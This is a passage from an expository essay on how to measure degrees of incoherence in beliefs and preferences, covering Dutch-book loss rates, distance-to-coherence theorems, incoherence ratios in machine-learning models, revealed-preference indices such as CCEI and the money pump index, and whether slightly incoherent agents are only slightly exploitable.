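A rate of incoherence therefore means little unless we know how the bets were sized. Sizing them differently can also change which of two agents counts as more incoherent.

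### Where the rates disagree

Suppose an agent knows that an envelope contains exactly $10 but will pay more than $10 for it. If it pays $10.01, it is certain to lose a cent, which is also the most it can lose, so its loss divided by the bookie's escrow is 1. If it pays $15, it loses $5 out of a possible $5, and the rate is still 1. With the gambler's escrow, the rate is infinite for both errors, because the trader can't lose on either sale and so its escrow is zero. Schervish and colleagues point out that the neutral rate grows with the size of the error. In this example it is 0.01 for the small mistake and 5 for the large one.

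The neutral rate, oddly, depends on how the agent packages its prices. If the agent prices ten such envelopes as a single item, its loss on that item is ten times as large, but the neutral size is still one unit. Schervish and colleagues don't find this troubling, since an incoherent agent could price the bundle differently from its parts anyway. The problem doesn't arise if every bet pays either $1 or nothing.

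The pattern of an agent's errors can matter as well as their total size. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999), in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models*, compare two agents who buy $1 bets on three events, exactly one of which will happen. One agent will pay $0.50 for each bet. The other will pay $0.60, $0.70 and $0.20. Both sets of prices add up to $1.50 when they should add up to at most $1. Against the agent with equal prices, the trader sells all three bets and makes $0.50 while risking $1.50, a rate of 1/3 by the gambler's escrow. Against the other agent, the trader gets a higher rate by selling only the first two bets. They bring in $1.30 and pay out at most $1, so the trader makes at least $0.30 while risking $0.70, a rate of 3/7. By the bookie's escrow, both agents have a rate of 1/3.

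An agent that is already incoherent can set another incoherent price without making its score worse. Suppose it will buy or sell $1 bets on three horses at 30 cents each, although one of the three must win. The agent is then asked to price a ticket that pays $10 if the first horse wins, $20 if the second wins, and nothing if the third wins. At the agent's own probabilities the ticket is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = $9, but those probabilities add up to only 0.9. According to a result in the 1999 paper, any price from $9 to $11 leaves the trader's best rate of profit unchanged. The ticket is worth $9 if the missing 0.1 is given to the third horse, and $11 if it is given to the second.

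Schervish and colleagues also apply their method to statisticians who always test hypotheses at the 0.05 level. Such a test rejects a true hypothesis 5% of the time, however precise the data are. In their example, a statistician uses one measurement with normally distributed error to decide whether an unknown quantity is 0 or 1. Either kind of wrong answer carries a loss of 1. The statistician uses the most powerful test at the 0.05 level whether the error has a standard deviation of 1 or 2.

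With a standard deviation of 1, switching from the 0.05 level to the 0.10 level would raise the chance of a mistake by 5 percentage points if the quantity is 0, and lower it by about 13 points if the quantity is 1. Someone who refuses this switch acts as if the probability that the quantity is 0 were at least 0.7217. With a standard deviation of 2, switching from the 0.05 level to the 0.01 level would lower the chance of a mistake by 4 points if the quantity is 0, and raise it by about 9 points if the quantity is 1. Someone who refuses this switch acts as if the same probability were at most 0.6975. No probability meets both conditions, so a trader could combine the two refusals into a sure loss for the person who makes them.

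With the bookie's escrow and the sum rule, the rate for this pair of exchanges is 0.02363. A better choice of alternative tests raises it to 0.08341, the maximum for these two standard deviations. The statistician's two tests would be optimal at probabilities of 0.7586 and 0.6676. If d is the difference between these probabilities, the maximum rate is d/(1 + d).

Statisticians don't trade tests for money, so nobody is likely to collect this 8%, and Schervish and colleagues have to treat a preference between tests as a willingness to bet. They also prove that trades of this kind can't produce a Dutch book when the statistician tests 0 against all other values, instead of just against 1, and the losses from the two kinds of mistake are fixed.

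### Distance from the nearest coherent beliefs

Another approach measures how much an agent would have to change its beliefs to make them coherent, without considering bets. Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, discusses Joshua, who believes to degree 0.2 that a coin will land heads and to degree 0.2 that it will land tails. By straight-line distance, the nearest coherent beliefs are 0.5 and 0.5. Joshua would have to raise each belief by 0.3 to reach them, so the *Manhattan distance*, which adds up the changes, is 0.6. By that measure, 0.2 and 0.8 are just as near as 0.5 and 0.5.

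These distances match the sure losses that a trader could inflict. Joshua will sell a $1 bet on heads and a $1 bet on tails for 20 cents each. He collects 40 cents and pays out $1, so he loses 60 cents. The loss is 0.3 of the total stakes, the same as the change in each belief, and 0.6 of the largest stake, the same as the Manhattan distance.

De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, prove two results that hold for any set of unconditional degrees of belief. The neutral/sum rate equals the smallest m such that the agent could become coherent without changing any belief by more than m, and the neutral/max rate equals the Manhattan distance to the nearest coherent beliefs.

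Half of the proof for the Manhattan distance is short. Suppose d is the smallest total change in an agent's beliefs that would make them coherent. At the coherent prices, no set of bets guarantees a loss, so the agent at least breaks even in some outcome. If no stake is larger than $1, going back to the original prices costs the agent at most $d, so the sure loss can't be more than $d. The other half, that some set of bets extracts $d, follows from the duality theorem of linear programming. De Bona and Finger also show that the escrow rates correspond to proportional changes. In the rain example, the agent must cut each 0.6 by a sixth to reach 0.5, which matches its rate of 0.17 under the bookie's escrow and the sum rule.

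If we define incoherence as the largest sure loss per dollar staked, the claim that loss rises with incoherence is true by definition. The theorem makes the claim informative, because we can measure the distance to the nearest coherent beliefs without mentioning bets, and that distance still equals a maximum loss. The claim therefore holds exactly at a single moment for an agent that accepts any bet at its own prices.

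It holds for more than one distance, though, and different distances can rank agents differently. Suppose Ann believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain and to degree 0.6 that it won't, but is otherwise coherent. Ben makes a slightly smaller mistake on each of ten unrelated questions, giving 0.59 to yes and 0.59 to no. The neutral/sum rate ranks Ann as more incoherent, at 0.1 to Ben's 0.09, but the Manhattan distance ranks Ben as more incoherent, at 1.8 to Ann's 0.2.

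The neutral/sum rate gives this result because it depends only on the most profitable set of bets, so Ben's other nine mistakes don't affect it. De Bona and Finger report that the philosopher Julia Staffel thinks the rates proposed by Schervish and colleagues give unreasonable results in some cases. She prefers to fix the stake on each bet instead of the total, so the trader either bets exactly $1 on or against a proposition or doesn't bet on it. De Bona and Finger found that some incoherent agents can't be Dutch-booked on those terms, and therefore allow any stake up to $1. This turns her measure into the neutral/max rate, which corresponds to the Manhattan distance. This pair is better for scoring an agent's beliefs as a whole, because it counts every mistake.

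A trader might still prefer the neutral/sum rate. With $20 of stakes to divide among its bets, it could take $2 from Ann but only $1.80 from Ben. If the limit were instead $1 on each bet, it could take 20 cents from Ann and $1.80 from Ben. Which of them is more exploitable therefore depends on what limits the trader. Even a good measure of exploitability may not measure how useful a set of beliefs is, since Konek argues that immunity to Dutch books is a poor indicator of how well beliefs guide action.

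### Incoherence over time

An agent's score can change as it learns. Suppose a racegoer has a degree of belief of 0.3 in a dry track and a win for Archer, 0.3 in a dry track and a loss, and 0.6 in a dry track. These three figures are coherent. The racegoer also gives 0.3 to a wet track and a win, and 0.3 to a wet track and a loss, but only 0.4 to a wet track. After seeing the track, the racegoer follows the usual rule for updating and divides by the probability they had given to what they saw. If the track is dry, they now give 0.5 to a win and 0.5 to a loss. If it is wet, they give 0.75 to each. Whether the racegoer's beliefs become coherent or much less coherent than before depends only on the weather. Babic argues that comparisons of rationality between incoherent agents are unduly sensitive to luck for this sort of reason.

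An agent whose beliefs are coherent at each moment can still be incoherent in how it updates them. In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) study this in machine-learning models that revise their predictions as data arrive. They compare a model's current prediction with its *expected future prediction*, the average of the predictions it would make after each possible piece of new data, weighted by the probability the model assigns to that data. The model is coherent for that prediction and update if the two are equal.

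Suppose a weather model gives a 0.6 probability of rain on Saturday and equal probabilities of a high or low pressure reading tomorrow. After a high reading, its probability of rain would fall to 0.4, and after a low reading it would stay at 0.6. Its expected future prediction is therefore 0.5, which doesn't match its current one.

Reason and colleagues use a construction from the philosophers Paul Teller and David Lewis to turn such a mismatch into a sure loss. Applied to the weather model, it takes three trades, all at the model's own prices:

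1. Today, the trader sells the model a contract that pays $1 if it rains on Saturday, for 60 cents.
2. Also today, the trader buys from the model a contract that pays tomorrow's price of the rain contract, whatever that turns out to be. The model expects this price to average 50 cents, so it charges 50 cents.
3. Tomorrow, the trader buys the rain contract from the model at the new price.

Tomorrow's price is either 40 or 60 cents. The model pays that amount on the second contract and gets it back from the third trade. If it rains on Saturday, the model collects $1 and owes $1. It therefore loses today's 10-cent difference regardless of the pressure or the weather.

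To limit the stakes, Reason and colleagues require that the model's wealth always cover the most it might have to pay on the contracts it has sold. Let D be the *total variation distance* between the current and expected future predictions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. In the example, D is 0.1. If the model starts with a wealth of 1 and the stake is s, it has 1 − sD left after today's trades. This has to cover a possible payment of s, so s can be at most 1/(1 + D). The sure loss is sD, so its largest value is

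D/(1 + D).

For D = 0.1, this is about 9% of the model's wealth. For D = 1, the largest possible value, it is half.

No other set of trades at the model's prices does better. If L is the sure loss, the limit on liabilities means the payoff from today's rain contracts can vary by at most 1 − L across outcomes. L can't exceed D times that variation, so L ≤ D(1 − L), which rearranges to L ≤ D/(1 + D). The formula for the statistician's two tests has the same form, with the gap between two implied probabilities in place of D.

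The loss therefore rises steadily with the mismatch, and nearly equals it when the mismatch is small. The loss doesn't depend on which of the two predictions is more accurate. But the trader needs to know how the model will update, and the model has to keep trading at its own prices.

D is hard to estimate for a real model, because each possible update takes computing time and a limited sample of updates gives a biased estimate. Reason and colleagues therefore use a different score, the *incoherence ratio*. They draw possible data from the model's own forecasts, update the model on the data, record how its prediction moves, and repeat. If the model is coherent, the movements average to zero. The ratio is the square of the average movement divided by the variance of the movements. In the weather example, the prediction either falls by 0.2 or stays where it is. The average movement is −0.1,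 its square is 0.01, and the variance is also 0.01, so the ratio is 1.

A high ratio doesn't imply a high possible loss, because the ratio compares a model's systematic error with how much it learns, while a trader profits from the error alone. Suppose tomorrow's reading would settle the matter, moving the model's prediction to 0 or 1 with equal probability. The expected future prediction is still 0.5, so D remains 0.1 and a trader could still take 9% of the model's wealth. But the prediction now falls by 0.6 or rises by 0.4, which gives a variance of 0.25 and a ratio of only 0.04.

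Reason and colleagues measured the ratio for many kinds of model on eight datasets. The models ranked similarly across datasets, with rank correlations of at least 0.88, but the ratios themselves varied, so they can be compared only within a problem. Accurate models were not always coherent. Some version of TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data, was the most accurate model on seven of the eight datasets. Yet on every classification dataset, TabPFN's ratio was at least ten times that of the full Laplace approximation, a generally less accurate method.

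Their other experiments tested whether incoherence leads to bad decisions when no trader is involved. A model had to choose which data to collect next to reduce its uncertainty as much as possible. One formula measures this reduction from the model's current prediction, and another measures it from the expected future prediction. Both formulas choose the same data if the model is coherent, but they may choose different data if it isn't. In one experiment, a simplified regression model chose worse data than random selection would have when it used the current prediction, but did almost as well as an exactly coherent model when it used the expected future prediction.

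In a larger test with eight approximate models and 1,000 simulated environments, the two formulas disagreed on 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model. Models with a higher incoherence ratio generally had larger differences between the formulas' scores (rank correlation 0.73). But the ratio did not determine how often those differences changed the choice, because that also depends on how close the best options are. The ratio also did not predict how much worse a changed choice would be, which depended mainly on the model's accuracy.

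Two of the eight models had nearly the same incoherence score, but the average loss per decision was about 26 times as high for one as for the other. For the first, a neural network trained by a method called Bayes by backprop, the formulas disagreed on 80% of decisions, with an average loss of 0.030 per disagreement on the scale used to score predictions. For the second, an incremental transformer neural process, they disagreed on 26%, with an average loss of 0.0035 per disagreement.

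## Measuring incoherence in preferences and choices

To measure how incoherent an agent's preferences are, an observer usually has to infer them from its choices. Economists have inferred preferences from purchases since Paul Samuelson's work on revealed preference theory in the 1930s.

An agent that buys a basket of goods x at prices p *reveals a preference* for x over another basket y if y would have cost no more (p·x ≥ p·y, where p·x is the cost of x at those prices). The preference is strict if y would have cost less (p·x > p·y).

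Suppose apples cost $2 and pears $1 one week, and a shopper buys 4 apples and 2 pears for $10. A basket of 2 apples and 4 pears would have cost $8. The next week, apples cost $1 and pears $2, and the shopper buys 2 apples and 4 pears, again for $10. The first week's basket would now have cost $8. The shopper has revealed a strict preference for each basket over the other.

The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) forbids any chain of revealed preferences that leads from a basket back to itself and includes a strict preference. The economist S. N. Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if it fits some continuous utility function that always increases with more goods. A list fits a utility function if the shopper could never have afforded a basket with a higher utility than the one they bought. Like the vNM theorem, Afriat's theorem gives only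 a yes or a no, so economists have devised scores for how badly a list of purchases fails.

### Five scores for the same purchases

The *critical cost efficiency index* (CCEI) is Afriat's own score and, according to Polisson and Quah's *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability* (2024), the most common one in applied work. It ignores small overpayments. For a number e between 0 and 1, a purchase counts as revealing a preference only over baskets that cost at most e times what the shopper spent. The CCEI is the upper limit of the values of e at which no violation of GARP remains. With e at 0.8, the shopper's $10 counts as $8, exactly the price of the other basket. Neither preference is strict any longer, so the CCEI is 0.8. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* that a CCEI of 0.95 means the purchases fit a utility function on which each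 basket bought is better than anything more than 5% cheaper.

The *money pump index* comes from Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*. They imagine a trader who sells the shopper each basket at the current prices and restocks with the other basket in the cycle. The trader starts with 4 apples and 2 pears. In the first week it sells them for $10 and buys 2 apples and 4 pears for $8. In the second week it sells those for $10 and buys back its original stock for $8. It has made $4 on sales of $20, so the index is 0.2. For a cycle of n purchases, the formula is

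Σ p_k·(x_k − x_{k+1}) / Σ p_k·x_k,

where x_k is the basket bought at prices p_k and the basket after the last one is the first.

The *Houtman-Maks index* is based on the fewest choices one must discard to make the rest consistent. In this example, discarding either of the two choices is enough. Each discarded choice counts equally, whether the shopper overpaid by a penny or by half the budget.

In *Measuring Rationality with the Minimum Cost of Revealed Preference Violations*, Dean and Martin (2016) propose the *minimum cost index* to capture both the number and severity of violations. It discards revealed preferences instead of choices. The cost of discarding a preference is the amount the shopper would have saved by buying the other basket, and the index is the lowest total cost of breaking every cycle, divided by total spending. Discarding either of the shopper's preferences costs $2,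 so the index is 2/20, or 0.1.

*Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) defines the *total money pump* as the most a trader could make over the whole history by buying the same baskets in a different order. With two baskets there is only one other order, so the total is $4.

A second shopper shows how these scores can conflict. This shopper buys the same basket in the first week, but buys 1 apple and 4 pears for $9 in the second. The second basket would have cost $6 in the first week, and the first basket would have cost $8 in the second, so the shopper overpaid by $4 in the first week and $1 in the second.

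| Score | First shopper | Second shopper | More consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCEI | 0.80 | 0.89 | Second shopper |
| Money pump index | 0.20 | 0.26 | First shopper |
| Choices to discard | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | Neither |
| Minimum cost index | 0.10 | 0.05 | Second shopper |
| Total money pump | $4 of $20 | $5 of $19 | First shopper |

The CCEI and the minimum cost index break a cycle by removing its smallest mistake. For the second shopper, that is the $1 mistake, so the $4 mistake doesn't affect either index. The money pump index adds the two mistakes together.

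Echenique, Lee and Shum give an extreme example of this. With one choice of numbers, an agent makes a cycle of three purchases costing 10 cents, 10 cents and $1. The next basket in the cycle would have cost the same at the time of each 10-cent purchase, and 1 cent at the time of the $1 purchase. The CCEI is 1, since any reduction in e, however small, breaks the two ties, but the money pump index is 99/120, or about 0.83. So an agent can have a perfect CCEI and still overpay by most of what it spends.

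In practice the scores agree more often than this suggests. Chen and colleagues studied 1,055 people, computed every score except the total money pump, and found an average rank correlation of about 0.81 between pairs of scores. The Houtman-Maks and money pump indices had the lowest correlation, at 0.64 for choices in an experiment and 0.58 for supermarket purchases.

### What the trader's profit measures

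The total money pump can be positive even when the purchases satisfy GARP. Suppose someone buys 2 pears for $4 when apples cost $1 and pears $2, and later buys 3 apples and a pear for $7 when apples cost $2 and pears $1. The second basket would have cost $5 on the first occasion, more than the $4 the shopper spent, so there is no cycle. But buying the two baskets in the opposite order would have cost $7 instead of $11, so the total money pump is $4.

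Lanier and colleagues show that the total money pump is zero exactly when the purchases fit a *quasilinear* utility function, in which an extra dollar is always worth the same to the shopper. A coherent shopper whose budget varies from week to week may not have such a utility function. They also prove that the total money pump equals the least utility, measured in dollars, that the shopper could have wasted if their utility function is quasilinear.

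The shopper could have bought the same baskets in the trader's order, which would have given the same total utility under any utility function and saved exactly what the trader makes. The waste is therefore at least as large as the trader's profit. Proving that it is no larger than the trader's maximum profit takes more work. As in De Bona and Finger's theorem about beliefs, the most a trader can make equals a distance from the nearest coherent agent, but coherence here requires more than having a utility function.

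The trader's profit is also a strange kind of exploitation, because it costs the first shopper nothing. They pay $10 a week whether the fruit comes from the trader or from the shop. Apart from the fruit it passes on, the trader sells two apples and buys two pears when apples are expensive, and does the reverse when pears are expensive. It could make the same $4 from a consistent shopper who buys 2 apples and 6 pears in the first week and 6 apples and 2 pears in the second. That shopper also buys two of each fruit when it costs $2, and the trader can supply them from stock it bought for $1 each.

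The inconsistent shopper could have bought the same two baskets for $4 less by buying them in the opposite weeks. The money pump index is best understood as a measure of this waste. To be pumped like the coffee drinker, the shopper would have to trade one basket and $2 for the other, then pay another $2 to swap back. Their purchases suggest that they might accept these trades, but nobody has offered them. Echenique, Lee and Shum call their trader a fictional character and take no position on whether real traders drive such consumers out of the market.

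### Scoring long histories

The number of possible cycles grows very quickly with the number of purchases. Echenique, Lee and Shum count about 4.4 × 10²⁵ for a household with 26 purchases, so they look only at cycles of up to four purchases. Because the money pump index applies to one cycle at a time, they score a household by the mean or median index over its violations.

Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2013), in a comment also titled *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, show that the mean and median are computationally hard to find, which makes them impractical for large datasets. They recommend the maximum and minimum over all cycles instead. A computer can find these in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of purchases.

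The CCEI is also easy to compute, but the Houtman-Maks index is not. Shiozawa (2015), in *Note on goodness-of-fit measures for the revealed preference test*, proves that the minimum cost index is hard to compute too, by turning any diagram of points and arrows into a shopping history. Each point gets its own good and its own week, in which the shopper buys one unit of that good for $2. If an arrow leads from that point to another, the other point's good costs $1 that week. All remaining goods cost $3. Each arrow then becomes a revealed preference with an overpayment of $1. The lowest cost of breaking the cycles, in dollars, therefore equals the smallest number of arrows one must delete to remove every cycle, and nobody knows an efficient method for finding that number in general. niplav's proposed repair for inconsistent preferences poses a very similar problem. Exact scores on the hard indices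 are practical for short histories, but long ones may require approximations.

Most of these scores also need prices. In *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, Apesteguia and Ballester propose the *swaps index* for agents that choose from menus without prices, as the coffee drinker does. Given a ranking of the options, a choice needs one swap for each option on the menu that ranks above the chosen one. The ranking's total is the sum of these swaps over all the choices, weighted by how often each choice occurs, and the index is the lowest total that any ranking achieves. If the coffee drinker faces each pair of cups once, the ranking "one lump, two lumps, three lumps" explains every choice but one, and that choice needs one swap. Choosing the fifth favorite from a menu would need four. The swaps index therefore distinguishes a near miss from a much worse choice, which counting reversed arrows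 does not.

### Violations in a supermarket

Echenique, Lee and Shum applied the money pump index to the food purchases of 494 households at four grocery stores in a large Midwestern city between June 1991 and June 1993. They grouped each household's purchases into 26 four-week periods. About 80% of the households (395) violated GARP in at least one pair of periods. One more household violated it only in cycles of three or four periods.

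The violations were mostly small. Among households with violations, the average index was about 6%, which Echenique, Lee and Shum convert to $12.80 out of the average monthly food bill of $213. The index is a share of spending only in the periods that form a cycle, so it doesn't mean that a trader could have taken 6% of everything these households spent on food. The median household with violations had only two pairs of periods that formed a cycle, out of a possible 325. At the average figures, one pair would be worth about $26 and two about $51, or roughly 1% of two years' food spending.

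Even these losses may not reflect inconsistent preferences. The data contained shelf prices, but some households paid less because they used coupons. Echenique, Lee and Shum tested whether price errors as large as the typical variation in coupon discounts could explain the violations. Errors of that size could explain all of them, and even when they assumed errors a fifth as large, they could reject consistency in only about 5% of cases. They acknowledge that the test, by design, rejects consistency too rarely. It also assumes that an extra dollar was worth the same to the household in each period. So the shoppers may have been fully consistent, but the results don't establish that they were.

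When Echenique, Lee and Shum replaced the households' purchases with random ones at the same prices and spending, only three or four of the 494 simulated households violated GARP. By this test, random shoppers look far more consistent than real ones. A household can violate GARP only if its budgets cross and its purchases fall in certain places, and random purchases often don't fall there. We therefore need to know how demanding a test was before treating a high score as a sign of good decision-making.

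In the supermarket data, the correlation between the money pump index and one minus the CCEI was 0.78 for pairs, but fell to 0.63 when the analysis included cycles of three and 0.52 when it included cycles of four. One would expect this decline if the CCEI ignores everything but the weakest link in a cycle.

### Fitting a utility function is not enough

GARP tests whether an agent's choices fit some utility function over baskets of goods. This is much weaker than vNM-coherence, which requires the agent to rank lotteries by expected utility, so an agent can satisfy GARP perfectly without being vNM-coherent.

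Suppose that instead of apples and pears, an agent uses 10 tokens to buy dollars in two accounts, heads and tails, and a fair coin determines which one pays out. At first, a dollar in the heads account costs 2 tokens and a dollar in the tails account costs 1. Later the prices are reversed. An agent that always puts everything in the heads account gets $5 there at the first prices and $10 at the second. These choices satisfy GARP, and the CCEI is 1. Yet at the first prices the agent took an even chance of $5 when the tails account offered an even chance of $10. An expected utility maximiser that knows the coin is fair and prefers more money to less would not do this.

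Echenique, Imai and Saito (2018), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, argue that the CCEI is the wrong measure of how far choices depart from expected utility, because it corrects choices by shrinking budgets, while expected utility restricts how an agent responds to relative prices. For example, if both accounts are equally likely to pay, a risk-averse agent should never put more money in the more expensive one. If an agent does, changing the size of the budget can't make that choice consistent with expected utility and risk aversion.

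Their own measure is based on how badly the agent would have to misjudge prices for its choices to make sense. For each choice, one may multiply the relative price of the two accounts by any factor between 1/(1 + e) and 1 + e. The measure is the smallest e for which all the choices maximise expected utility at the adjusted prices, using a single utility function. They allow only utility functions on which each additional dollar is worth no more than the one before, which rules out a taste for risk. A value of 0 means the choices fit expected utility exactly.

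For the agent that puts everything in the heads account, e is 1. At the first prices, money in that account was twice as expensive as money in the other. The choice makes sense only if the agent perceived the two prices as equal, and so misjudged the relative price by a factor of 2.

The fruit shopper's purchases, treated as investments in the two accounts, also give an e of 1. The shopper put 4 in the expensive account and 2 in the cheap one, spending 10 tokens on an even chance of $4 or $2. Reversing the amounts would have given them the same chance for 8 tokens. So these two agents are equally far from expected utility, although one has a CCEI of 0.8 and the other 1.

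The error could instead be in the agent's beliefs or utilities. The agent might have believed that heads was twice as likely as tails, or valued a dollar on heads twice as much as a dollar on tails. Echenique, Imai and Saito prove that the smallest e is the same whether one adjusts prices, beliefs or utilities. When an agent spreads its money optimally, the price of a dollar in each account is proportional to the probability of a payout times the utility of an extra dollar there, so an error of a given factor in any of the three has the same effect on this condition. Choices alone therefore can't show whether an agent has bad beliefs or strange preferences.

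The measure was applied to three earlier experiments, one in the Netherlands and two in the United States, with 3,724 participants. Each participant divided a budget between two accounts, which were equally likely to pay out, 25 times at different prices. About 21% of participants (795) had a critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) of 1, but only five made choices that fit expected utility exactly.

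Most participants weren't close to an exact fit, though that is a demanding standard over 25 choices. The median e ranged from 2.1 to 2.7 across the experiments, so the relative price or the odds would have to be off by a factor of between three and four to explain the typical participant's worst choice. On average, participants made the mistake of putting more money in the more expensive account in six to nine of their 25 choices. The CCEI was a poor way to identify the participants who fit badly. Its correlation with e was only −0.18, −0.12 and −0.35 in the three experiments, and people who very often made this mistake did not necessarily have a lower CCEI.

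However, a large e need not mean a large loss. One participant divided the money almost equally every time, but the differences of around 1% went in the wrong direction often enough to produce an e of 4.39. An extremely cautious expected utility maximiser would split the money equally, and deviating from that by 1% loses almost nothing. This participant gets a perfect score on a version of the CCEI that Polisson and colleagues designed for expected utility. Another participant in the same experiment had a much lower e, 0.78, but scored only 0.66 on that version. Both had an ordinary CCEI of 1.

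For preferences, then, a large distance from coherence can go with a small loss, even when both measures concern expected utility. Someone trying to exploit the near-equal splitter would gain very little. The value of e also depends on a person's single worst choice, so it may reflect one careless click. Echenique, Imai and Saito recommend checking for this by dropping a choice or two and recalculating e.

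### Is consistency a trait?

The claim that more coherent agents profit from less coherent ones assumes that an agent's coherence carries over from one situation to another. Chen and colleagues tested this assumption with customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They had records of the meat and vegetables that 1,055 customers bought in each month of 2019 and 2020. The same customers then divided money between two equally likely accounts 22 times in an experiment.

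The average CCEI was almost the same in both settings, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. But consistency in one setting did not predict consistency in the other. The correlation was close to zero and statistically insignificant for the CCEI and for the Houtman-Maks, money pump and minimum cost indices.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues gave 302 other customers three tasks with a similar format. One was the same investment task, another involved dividing money with a stranger, and the third involved spending a food budget on ham and tomatoes. Here consistency did carry over to some extent:

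| Comparison of CCEI scores | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Investment and sharing tasks | 0.41 |
| Investment and food tasks | 0.31 |
| Sharing and food tasks | 0.25 |
| Different pairs of food categories in the supermarket | −0.05 to 0.17 |
| Different pairs of years in the supermarket | 0.11 to 0.19 |
| Investment task and supermarket purchases | About 0 |

The format of a task may matter more than its subject. The on-screen task of choosing ham and tomatoes was about food, like the supermarket purchases, but people's consistency in it was related to their consistency in the on-screen investment task. Chen and colleagues suspect that when tasks look alike, people use similar rules of thumb, such as picking an option near the middle when the prices are similar. Of the people who did this in the investment task, 45% also did it in the sharing task, compared with 20% of the others.

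Noise is the obvious alternative explanation. A customer's supermarket score in one year barely predicts their score in other years, so we can't expect it to predict much else. Chen and colleagues also tested whether each person's choices were more consistent than a random reshuffling of them. At the 5% level, 77% of people passed this test in the experiment, but only 23% passed it for their supermarket purchases. Some of the apparent inconsistency is probably a change in tastes, since customers' preferences between meat and vegetables were different in spring than in autumn and winter.

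Noise doesn't seem to fully explain the near-zero correlation between the supermarket and the experiment, though. When Chen and colleagues made stronger assumptions about customers' preferences, the supermarket scores became substantially more stable, but the correlation stayed near zero. Different things also predicted consistency in each setting. People who shopped more often were more consistent in the supermarket but not in the experiment. People who did better on a short intelligence test made fewer experimental choices that were worse at the same odds, but were no more consistent as shoppers. Practice also helped within the experiment, where the average CCEI rose from 0.967 in the first half to 0.981 in the second.

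The moderate correlations between on-screen tasks suggest that people may have some general capacity for coherence, and one study of shoppers can't settle the question. But a score from one domain is weak evidence about another. If Ann is more consistent than Ben when buying food but less consistent when investing, there may be no answer to which of them is more coherent overall. A trader who wants to exploit either of them needs to know how that person chooses in the market where they will trade.

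## Whether a slightly incoherent agent is only slightly exploitable

According to one argument, nobody can be only slightly incoherent, because a single inconsistency makes an agent implicitly indifferent between everything. This challenges the idea, which seems natural, that an agent's losses grow with the size of its inconsistency.

Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It will buy an apple for $2 and then sell it for $1, ending up a dollar poorer with the same number of apples. If it instead buys for $1 and sells for $2, it gains a dollar. So it can gain or lose any number of dollars without making a trade it objects to. It can gain or lose apples too, for example by selling one for $1 and then losing the dollar. A chain of acceptable trades can therefore take it from any combination of apples and money to any other.

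Economists draw this with *indifference curves*, which connect combinations of goods an agent likes equally. A coherent agent's curves never cross, so each trade it accepts keeps it on the same curve or moves it to a better one. This agent has two sets of curves that cross each other, and it can reach any point on the graph by switching between them.

The problem can spread to other goods. If the agent values an apple at both $1 and $2, and a loaf of bread at $2, then it values the loaf at both two apples and one. This resembles the rule in logic that anything follows from a contradiction. If the argument is right, an agent whose two prices for an apple differ by a cent is no safer than one whose prices differ by a dollar, since a trader could take everything from either.

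AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* suggests nearly the opposite. It compares a creature that values red balls 12 times as much as blue balls with one that values them inconsistently, and treats the two as very similar, except that the consistent one is a little less wasteful. The two views are compatible if the earlier one is about where an agent could end up after a chain of trades and this one is about where it is likely to end up.

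### From possible trades to actual losses

The claim that the agent is "implicitly" indifferent between everything is too strong. Inferring "$1 is as good as $2" from "an apple is as good as $1" and "an apple is as good as $2" requires transitivity, which this agent violates. Given a direct choice between $1 and $2, it takes the $2. The argument shows only that acceptable trades could lead the agent to any outcome. If offers arrived at random, the agent would buy at $1 and sell at $2 as often as the reverse, so it would break even on average. It loses steadily only if someone chooses the trades and some further assumptions hold.

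One assumption is that the agent accepts every trade in the chain. An agent that is indifferent to a trade can refuse it, although a penny discount should usually be enough to persuade it. The same assumption matters for Dutch books. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the agent will actually accept bets at its own odds in only some presentations of the argument, while in others its beliefs only make those bets acceptable.

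An agent may also notice what is happening. Suppose a prizewinner can choose between three sets of plates:

- five lovely plates
- the same five lovely plates and ten ugly ones
- five ordinary plates

The winner might prefer the second set to the first because the extra plates are free, the third to the second because its average quality is higher, and the first to the third because lovely plates are better than ordinary ones. A trader who charges 25 cents per swap could make 75 cents by leading the winner through this cycle once. But the winner would probably notice that they had the same plates as before and less money. If they refused to go around again, their preferences would still be cyclic, but their total loss would be 75 cents.

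The argument also assumes that trade is free and unlimited. Suppose each trade costs the trader 5 cents, and each round takes two trades. The trader makes 90 cents a round if the agent's two prices for an apple are a dollar apart, but loses 2 cents a round if they are 8 cents apart. Trading costs therefore fully protect agents with small inconsistencies, but only slightly reduce what a trader can make from agents with large ones.

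Even if trade is free, it takes time. A trader needs 100 rounds to take $100 from an agent whose prices are a dollar apart, and 10,000 rounds if they are a cent apart. If the agent reviews its prices every evening, it may correct them before the trader can complete 10,000 rounds.

Finally, the inconsistency may not spread to everything the agent values. If the agent has two prices for an apple only while it has more than $90, and it starts with $100, the trader can take about $10 before the curves stop crossing. The agent may also refuse to trade some things at all. Someone who would never sell a wedding ring can have very confused prices for fruit without putting the ring at risk. People with minor inconsistencies don't seem to regard everything as equally good, so either the damage usually stays local or people don't follow the chains of trades that would spread it.

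The size of an agent's inconsistency determines how much it loses per round, but a small inconsistency doesn't limit its total losses. Any limit comes from something else, such as the cost of trading, the agent's memory, or the goods it refuses to trade.

### What the theorems about distance prove

For beliefs, the claim that a slightly incoherent agent is only slightly exploitable rests on De Bona and Finger's theorem that the Manhattan distance to coherence equals the largest sure loss when no stake exceeds $1. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, use this result to explain why agents that can't be fully coherent should still try to get close, because each reduction in the distance reduces the largest sure loss by the same amount.

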